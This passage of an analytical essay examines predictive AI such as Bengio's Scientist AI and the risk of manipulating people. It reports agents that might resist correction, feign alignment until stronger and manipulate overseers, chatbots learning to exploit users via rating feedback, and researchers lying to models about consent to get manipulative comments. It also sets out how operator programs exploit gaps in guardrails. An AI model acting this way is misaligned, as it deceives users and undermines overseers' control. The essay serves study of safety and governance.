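Even with a record of earlier queries, the guardrail's rule does not count the risk that earlier answers added. After 99 answers in the example, the risk is already 12.4% if the system withholds the next one. Releasing it would raise the risk to 12.9%, a difference of 0.05 in log-odds, so the rule allows it. The record does help if the next answer would complete something dangerous.

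Bengio and colleagues recognise this and state a further condition for the whole sequence of releases:

logit Pₙ(H | the guarded system answers throughout) − logit Pₙ(H | the system is always silent) ≤ A_safe.

Pₙ is the ideal posterior, and A_safe is the largest total increase in log-odds that the designers will accept. The guardrail's rule for single answers does not guarantee that the total stays within A_safe. If A_safe were 0.5, the total increase from the 100 answers would be ten times the limit.

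When the number of releases is limited, the paper suggests dividing A_safe among them. With 100 releases, each could add at most 0.005, and the total risk would rise only from 0.1% to about 0.16%. But the guardrail would have to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 0.1005%, and current forecasts of human behaviour are far less precise than that.

The scaffold could instead keep a running total and stop when the budget is used up. At 0.05 per answer, a budget of 0.5 would allow ten answers. In the earlier renewal example, the company gained 1.5 percentage points by using the 0.5 forecaster to compare ten messages, and 3.9 by using it to compare 10,000. A limit of ten would therefore be worthwhile but far from complete protection, removing about three fifths of the company's gain.

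Someone also has to decide whether each user gets a separate budget or all users share one. With separate budgets, several users can pool their answers. A few heavy users can exhaust a shared budget, leaving nothing for the health agency. Even a single answer can affect many people, because the company can send the winning message to a million viewers. Bengio and colleagues leave running totals, periodic resets and changing thresholds to future work.

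### Writing manipulation down as a harm

H has to be an event that either happens or doesn't, and designers describe it in ordinary language. Bengio and colleagues call choosing H a very difficult normative question, and say that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem. They think an imperfect H is acceptable because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, and nothing trains the predictor to find its gaps.

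However, an operator's program can supply the pressure from outside. The renewal program picks the message with the highest forecast among those whose forecasts the guardrail releases. If some messages work by manipulating people in ways that H leaves out, the program will tend to pick them, because they work and the guardrail doesn't block their forecasts.

H could easily leave something out. The company could check "the viewer regrets renewing within a year" by asking, but this definition misses anyone whom the influence has left content, like Alice with her soothing assistant. "The viewer renews" would include these people, but it is far too broad because it also covers viewers who renew after an honest argument. "The viewer renews although she would have refused with full information and time to think" comes closer, but nobody observes what she would have done, and designers would have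 to say how much information and time she should have.

Nobody records whether a given viewer was manipulated in this sense, so the predictor has to infer it. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy claims to statements with a definite truth value, and say that Scientist AI is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth. Whether a message exploited someone's weakness may be partly a moral judgement. LawZero says the predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a particular moral principle, so designers could write one into H, and the dispute would then be about which principle to choose.

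The predictor can at least account for disagreement over what H means. Suppose H has two equally plausible readings. On one, releasing an answer raises the chance of H from 1% to 20%, and on the other the chance stays at 1%. Averaged over both, the chance rises from 1% to 10.5%, so Δ is about 2.45 and the scaffold withholds the answer. This caution is sensible for toxins, but for manipulation it could block a large share of harmless questions about how people respond to information, because philosophers disagree even about whether a surgeon who quotes the survival rate is manipulating the patient.

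Designers can avoid some of these difficulties by naming a concrete result. The paper's examples of H include severe mental-health harm to a set number of users, and the system persuading its operators to switch off monitoring. People could recognise either if it happened. Naming the result works less well for a renewed subscription or a vote, because these are ordinary events and the harm lies in how they came about.

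Whatever H is, the predictor has to forecast what a user will do with an answer and how other people will respond. LawZero says this poses no special problem, because the effects of an answer are "simply more causal chains for it to model". For many queries, then, the scaffold will have to send the predictor the kind of question about people that the public interface blocks. The system therefore still needs an accurate model of humans. In one of the digital-twin studies, simulated people found online targeting less intrusive than the real people did, and a guardrail with the same bias would release answers it should block.

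Query restrictions and guardrails therefore control access to the model of humans without making it less capable. An operator, a dishonest employee or someone who has stolen a copy can still ask it anything if they control the scaffold.

### The case for building systems without human models

Building a system without a human model would remove the need to guard one. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argued that researchers should put more effort into advanced AI systems that work without modelling people. By human models they mostly meant models of human judgement, such as what people will approve of, which can differ from what people would want on reflection.

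Kumar and Garrabrant's main argument is that a system's work is harder to check when the system has learned about the people checking it. Suppose an AI system designs a transport network for a new city and human reviewers assess it. If the system has no information about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has learned what reviewers like, the design may look good for that reason alone. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests, whose score is then a weaker measure of how well they know the subject.

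Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 candidate designs are good, and that reviewers approve 9 of the good ones and 9 of the 90 bad ones. Half of the approved designs are then good. If a system that has learned the reviewers' tastes makes the bad designs more appealing, the reviewers might approve 54 of them along with the same 9 good ones. Only one in seven approved designs would then be good, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

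Avoiding human models does not remove this problem entirely. If reviewers reject bad-looking designs and engineers adjust the system each time, the process as a whole still favours designs that fool reviewers. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker, because it acts only when somebody revises the system.

They also argue that mistakes in building a system are more dangerous when the system knows a lot about people, writing that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". A small error could turn a system that uses its knowledge to help people into one that uses it against them. In their example, reversing the sign of the objective would make a puzzle-solving system fail at puzzles, but it would make a system trained on human preferences pursue what people least want.

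OpenAI made a mistake of this kind later in 2019 while training a language model on human ratings. A bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write fluent, sexually explicit text, which raters had been told to rate very low.

Kumar and Garrabrant did not consider their arguments decisive, and they described several difficulties. A transport network is for people, so it is hard even to specify the task without describing them. Puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. People leave out things they care about when they write down a goal, and a system that models people can fill some of these gaps and may also perform better.

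### Replies to the case

Modelling people is closer to manipulating them when the model is a general predictor than when it has one narrow output. If a predictor can forecast the effect of any message on anyone, a short program is enough to turn its forecasts into a plan. Some critics doubt that modelling and manipulation are close, and their objection is fair for narrow models. For example, if a police department trained a simple statistical model to predict which crimes its detectives will solve, nobody would worry that the model was close to committing a crime they couldn't solve.

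A more serious objection is that useful systems need a great deal of information about what people want, and that information amounts to a human model. Developers who left it out would fall behind competitors who used it. On this view, research on systems without human models would matter mainly if developers agreed not to use them, or if one developer were so far ahead that it could stay ahead even with a less useful system.

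A system built for physics should never reason about people, so inspectors might be able to tell when it starts to. It is much harder to tell whether a system that reasons about people all the time is helping them or manipulating them. But people who train a system by judging its reasoning as well as its results reveal a lot about themselves to it, so keeping human models out of a system could mean giving up this kind of supervision. A highly capable system with goals of its own might also learn about people later, when the knowledge became useful to it.

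The case for leaving out human models is strongest for narrow scientific tools. A program can play Go or predict the shape of a protein without knowing how to manipulate people. But a system without human models cannot forecast sales, elections or public health.

### Taking the knowledge out afterwards

A language model learns about people from its training text, so a developer who didn't want it to have this knowledge would have to remove it later, a process called unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025) lists manipulation among the dangerous skills that models can learn in their initial training. It cites evidence that common safety training, including RLHF, mostly hides dangerous knowledge, which can resurface through hostile prompts or even by accident. Specialised unlearning methods have also proved easy to reverse. The paper's own method limits disruption to the rest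 of the model, and it outperformed earlier methods across several models and tasks.

Manipulation is hard to remove with these methods. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most studies try to remove specific pieces of training data, and it leaves the removal of abstract concepts and capabilities to future work. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge and removing toxic language are different problems, because models represent the two differently. Skill at manipulation probably involves both knowledge and language use, since it draws on facts about what makes people feel guilty and on ways of talking that have this effect.

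It is also hard to tell whether removal has worked, because a model that no longer answers questions about persuasion may still have the knowledge. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), another survey, concludes that stronger suppression need not mean better removal, and that the choice of recovery tests can change how methods compare. It also calls for reporting how well a model still performs at everything else.

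That loss could be large for knowledge of people. The same understanding of guilt, fear and trust that helps a manipulator also helps a teacher, a doctor or someone writing a warning label. A model without it might be unable to recognise manipulation when a user asks for help with a suspicious letter.

Scientist AI would lose even more without a human model, because it learns from text by working out why people wrote it. It would have no good way to tell an advertisement from a laboratory report.

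## Who carries the risk when the predictor has no goal

A useful predictor contains a detailed model of people regardless of the rules on access to it, and someone has to decide how to use its answers. The possible arrangements of predictors and agents differ in who sets the goal and whether anyone else can find out what it is.

| Arrangement | Who holds the goal | Who searches for actions | Who can see the goal | Who can stop it |
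|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person consults a predictor | The person | The person | The person; the provider sees only the questions | The person, or a provider that cuts off access |
| A program plans with a predictor | The operator, who writes it into the code | The program | Anyone allowed to read the code | The operator, or a provider that cuts off access |
| A predictor checks a separate agent | The agent; designers choose which harms to block | The agent | Anyone allowed to read the list of harms, though the agent's own goal may be hidden | The guardrail, one action at a time; the operator |
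| An agent has its own learned goal | The agent | The agent | Possibly nobody | The operator, unless the agent evades control |

### What improves when the goal is in the code

The video company's renewal program contains a line that names renewal as the outcome to maximise. An auditor can read that line and an engineer can change it, and the program will run the new version just as it ran the old one. By contrast, the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings learned to encourage vulnerable people's harmful urges without any written instruction to do so, and standard tests mostly missed this.

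An agent with its own goal may also resist correction. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't reach the goal otherwise. If it is weaker than the people overseeing it, its best strategy may be to appear aligned with them until that changes. It then has a reason to manipulate its overseers too. The renewal program won't manipulate the company's auditors unless somebody at the company adds them as a target.

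This is the main argument for moving goals out of the predictor, and it is a good one. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper requires explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes. The safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, which the 2025 paper leaves to guardrails, security around the system, and law.

But an auditor who can read the program's goal may still not know how the program achieves it. The goal looks harmless because every subscription business wants renewals, but the search may settle on a message that frightens lonely viewers. The auditor would have to read the chosen messages to discover this. The company's code is also private, so someone outside the company needs a right to inspect it.

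A visible goal can still be bad. If the company's program used a perfect predictor to maximise watch time, it would change the viewer's tastes for the same reason the recommender did. LawZero says its training produces neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but acknowledges that it doesn't produce a morally good system either.

People can also resist correction. If a regulator orders the company to stop maximising renewals, the company may resist even though the program won't. It has lawyers to contest the order, and it can move to another supplier if the predictor's provider cuts it off.

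Using the predictor to check a separate agent has a different weakness. Bengio told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in an interview that no guardrail could withstand a fully adversarial agent, because neural networks always make some mistakes and the agent could learn to find them. His solution is to train the agent and the guardrail together, as one network answering different kinds of question. The developer can then keep the agent away from cases where the guardrail is uncertain.

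That only helps a developer who controls both the predictor and the planner. A company that attaches its own planner to somebody else's guarded predictor is much closer to the adversarial case, especially if the planner can learn from which answers the guardrail blocked.

### The dispute over tool AI

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent would do the same calculation and then act on the result. Karnofsky thought much more capable AI could also work as a tool.

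His tool does more than predict, because it also searches for the best action. In the renewal example, it corresponds to the forecaster and the program together, with an employee deciding whether to send the message. Scientist AI's predictor leaves both the search and the decision to someone else.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied the same year that a driving route is unusually easy to check. Drivers care about a few things, such as time and distance, and the map shows them. A plan for a hard problem could have more consequences than anyone could read, so the tool would have to know which ones people would object to. Human approval would then be least reliable for the plans where people most needed the tool's help.

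Relying on the user's approval has a simpler problem in the case of manipulation. The employee who approves the message is not the viewer who receives it. The employee may understand the plan perfectly and approve it because it works.

Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argued that tool AIs would lose out to agents even if the tools were safer. The first reason is that having a person approve each action is slow and expensive. The second is that an agent can choose its own experiments, data and computations, which should make it better even at prediction.

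The economic argument is strong for conversations. Suppose the video company sends seven messages to each of a million viewers in the course of a conversation, and an employee spends 30 seconds approving each message. That takes about 58,000 hours, or more than 30 years of one person's working time. The company would save nearly all of that time by letting the program send messages without approval, but it would also remove the employee who might have objected, resigned or told a journalist.

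*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, applies the older objections to LawZero's proposal. For example, if someone asked Scientist AI how to cure cancer, the answer might include building an agent to do it. The post also argues that a laboratory that stops its AI from exploring will fall behind, partly because correlations can't identify causes without either causal assumptions or actions that test them. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are readily available, such as that causes generally precede effects.

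The point about causes is correct but limited. The platform's records made reminders look effective when they had no effect, and more records of the same kind would not have corrected the mistake. But the platform could run a randomised trial and add the results to the predictor's data, and the predictor could learn from them without having chosen the trial. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a predictor could learn from any agent's recorded experience, and that a program could use the predictor to estimate how informative an experiment would be. The objection therefore seems to be about speed and cost, which still matter in a competitive industry.

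Gwern's prediction about demand has held up well. Bengio said in the same interview that the world is demanding agents, and that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is to build one from the predictor. That agent would estimate how likely an action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that the organization is researching such agents and that the published safety case does not cover them.

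An operator who puts a loop around a predictor that has no goal creates an agent, but the agent's goal is still in code that people can read and change. Hidden aims become a danger again if the operator finds the loop too weak and trains the whole system on results instead. Gwern's economic argument is mostly a reason to expect the loop, while his argument about ability is a reason to expect training on results.

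Bengio expects Scientist AI to cost about as much to train as current models, and thinks it might be more capable because it would reason better about causes. LawZero hasn't yet shown this at scale. If he is wrong, operators will have a commercial reason to go back to training on results. Even if he is right, the viewer gains little protection from an operator who wants to manipulate her, because the operator can still do so using a loop with a readable goal.

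### One owner or many operators

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks a concentration of power is probably more likely than a loss of control to AI, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control by accident. He worries that a small group with very capable AI could watch its opponents, shape public opinion and build weapons, and that such a regime would be harder to remove than earlier dictatorships. LawZero's mathematical result would not help, because it doesn't cover misuse and the system's owner could remove the guardrail.

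Bengio and colleagues suggest using the guardrail against this danger by defining the harmful event as a concentration of economic, computational or political resources in one actor, which could be a third party. The scaffold would then withhold answers that made that event too likely. However, the designers choose the event, and an owner who wants power can leave this one out. The paper also raises the possibility, which its safety argument doesn't cover, that someone could engineer the prior or the data so that the ideal answers themselves steer events towards harm. People who relied on such a predictor would get answers that followed correctly from slanted evidence.

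Accurate models of humans probably give an advantage to organisations that already have an audience. A rival could buy the same predictor as a video platform, but the platform can run a new experiment on a million viewers every day and add the results to the predictor's data. It should therefore be better at predicting how those viewers will respond to a change in what they are shown. The platform also controls their feed, so it can act on these predictions immediately.

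Other dangers come from having many operators. Fraud, for example, does not require control of a large platform. Once a predictor and a planning script exist, each additional campaign costs little and no longer needs a team of skilled persuaders who might refuse to take part. Rescorla (2026), writing about AI and security, concludes that preventing sophisticated users from misusing models isn't practical. If so, access rules would mainly stop people with less skill or determination.

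These two fears have opposite remedies. Strict access rules reduce the number of people who can use a predictor to manipulate others, but they increase the advantage of whoever still has access. They may also shut out the consumer group that wanted to use the same forecaster to identify which messages to warn people about. Open access would let the consumer group use the forecaster, but any fraudster could use it too.

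Whether it is better to give a good predictor to everyone or only to some depends on the kind of manipulation. Rival political campaigns may partly cancel each other out, so giving only one of them the predictor could be worse than giving it to all of them. Rival fraudsters don't, because a pensioner who resists one may still lose her savings to another. A single rule for all questions about influence will therefore be wrong for one of these cases.

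In the interview, Bengio proposed addressing concentrated power through a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share the benefits, and not use it to dominate one another. A coalition of governments would control the most powerful systems, so that no single government or company did. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that twenty governments could jointly oppress everyone else, or that their leaders could turn on their own citizens, whereas a company at least has no army. Bengio acknowledged that there was no guarantee, and said that the coalition would need clear commitments and should eventually include the whole world.

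A coalition might stop one member from dominating the others, but it would not automatically stop each member from using the predictor on its own voters. The coalition would also need rules about domestic persuasion, and governments have a conflict of interest in writing those.

### Cases in which operators supplied the goal

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some of the invented authors claimed relevant personal experience, including a rape survivor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first had a language model guess the age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics of the person they were replying to from that person's earlier posts.

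People on the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. In a draft summary, the researchers reported that personalised AI comments earned a delta 18% of the time and AI comments written without personal details 17% of the time, compared with about 3% for human commenters. The small difference between the two AI conditions fits the British trials, in which personal information also added little.

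There are reasons to be cautious about the comparison with humans. The draft did not go through peer review, and the researchers decided not to publish after the forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The human figure includes casual commenters who may have made little effort. People who post on this forum also ask for counterarguments, and awarding a delta doesn't show that the change of mind lasted. The experiment does show fairly well that an operator could run such a campaign for months on a well-moderated forum without the members finding out.

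The researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that the people involved had given informed consent and that there was no need to worry about ethics or privacy. A model's reluctance to manipulate gives limited protection if the operator can lie to it about the circumstances. A predictor has no such reluctance, but its guardrail would have a similar problem, because it would have to estimate what an operator will actually do with an answer.

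In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had disrupted five covert political campaigns that used its models, and it linked them to Russia, China, Iran and an Israeli firm. The operators used the models for tasks such as writing comments, translating articles and fixing code. OpenAI found no sign that its models had meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences, and it rated none of the campaigns above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

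In April 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that ran more than 100 fake social media personas for clients with different political aims. The operators used Claude to write posts and to decide when each persona should like, share or comment on other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Claude worked out some of the tactics for goals that the clients supplied.

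These reports are weak evidence about persuasion in either direction. Reach and engagement don't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and neither company had a comparison group. The campaigns a company catches may also be less competent than those it misses. But the reports suggest that covert operators lacked a good way to reach people. The volunteers in persuasion trials had agreed to spend several minutes talking, whereas a fake account first has to get someone to notice it. A video platform doesn't have this problem, so the poor record of fake accounts is weak evidence of what a platform could do with the same models.

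### Who the law holds responsible

Operators have sometimes tried to pass responsibility to the machine. In a 2024 Canadian tribunal case, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about fares because the chatbot was legally distinct from the airline. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger who had relied on the advice. The case involved a mistake, not manipulation, but a similar defense would probably fail if a company blamed a predictor for manipulative messages that the company's own program had chosen.

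Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

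Because of the word "effect", the ban can cover a recommender whose engineers only wanted to increase watch time. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, a system can fall under the ban even if nobody meant it to manipulate. Their examples are a system that picks up manipulative techniques from its training text and one that learns to game human feedback. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

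The Act can cover a predictor that has no goal, because its definition of an AI system includes predictions among the possible outputs. A predictor that returns a probability to the video company does not use any technique on the viewer, but the system it forms with the company's program and the messaging service does. The company assembled and uses that system, so it would probably count as both its provider and its deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

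Whether the company has broken the ban depends largely on how much harm it caused. A viewer who pays for a few extra months of television has probably not suffered significant harm, however the company persuaded her, though EU consumer law on unfair commercial practices might still apply. Significant harm would be easier to establish if the program sold expensive loans to people already in debt. Article 5(1)(b) could also apply in that case, because it bans harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

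A regulator would also have to show that the person would otherwise have decided differently, which nobody can observe for an individual viewer. A goal written in code would help the regulator because, unlike a recommender trained on watch time, the program would leave a record of the outcome it was maximising, the messages it compared, and its forecast of what the viewer would do after each one. If the record included a forecast for sending no message, the regulator could use the company's own predictions to estimate how much difference the message made.

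Responsibility is less clear for the company that supplies the predictor. Under the guidelines, providers of general-purpose systems should build in safeguards against reasonably foreseeable misuse, as far as this is feasible and proportionate, and forbid banned uses in their terms. LawZero could hardly call misuse unforeseeable, since its own papers describe how it might happen. A provider that offers general forecasts behind a working guardrail has a much better defence than one that sells a service for finding the most effective message. A provider that lets customers download the predictor can still forbid manipulation in the licence but will seldom know whether they comply.

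The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals more directly with providers. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers must always assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The code describes this as the risk of "enabling" the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, in large populations or among people who make high-stakes decisions. A predictor can enable such distortion without having a goal, so a developer that had signed the code could not cite the lack of a goal as a reason to skip the assessment.

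A developer could argue that a predictor isn't a general-purpose model, but the argument would be weak for Scientist AI. The Commission's rough test combines a large amount of training computation with an ability to generate language, images or video. A system that returns only a number may seem to fail the second part, but Scientist AI's Explainer writes statements in ordinary language, and a short program could produce text by repeatedly querying the predictor for the probability of each possible next word.

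The code places no duties on operators, and its safety chapter does not cover small models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Hackenburg and colleagues made an open model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as GPT-4o, and its training took far fewer. A campaign that combined such a model with a forecaster and a selection rule would therefore fall outside the code's provisions on manipulation. Article 5 would still apply to the operator, but a regulator would have to identify the operator to enforce it.
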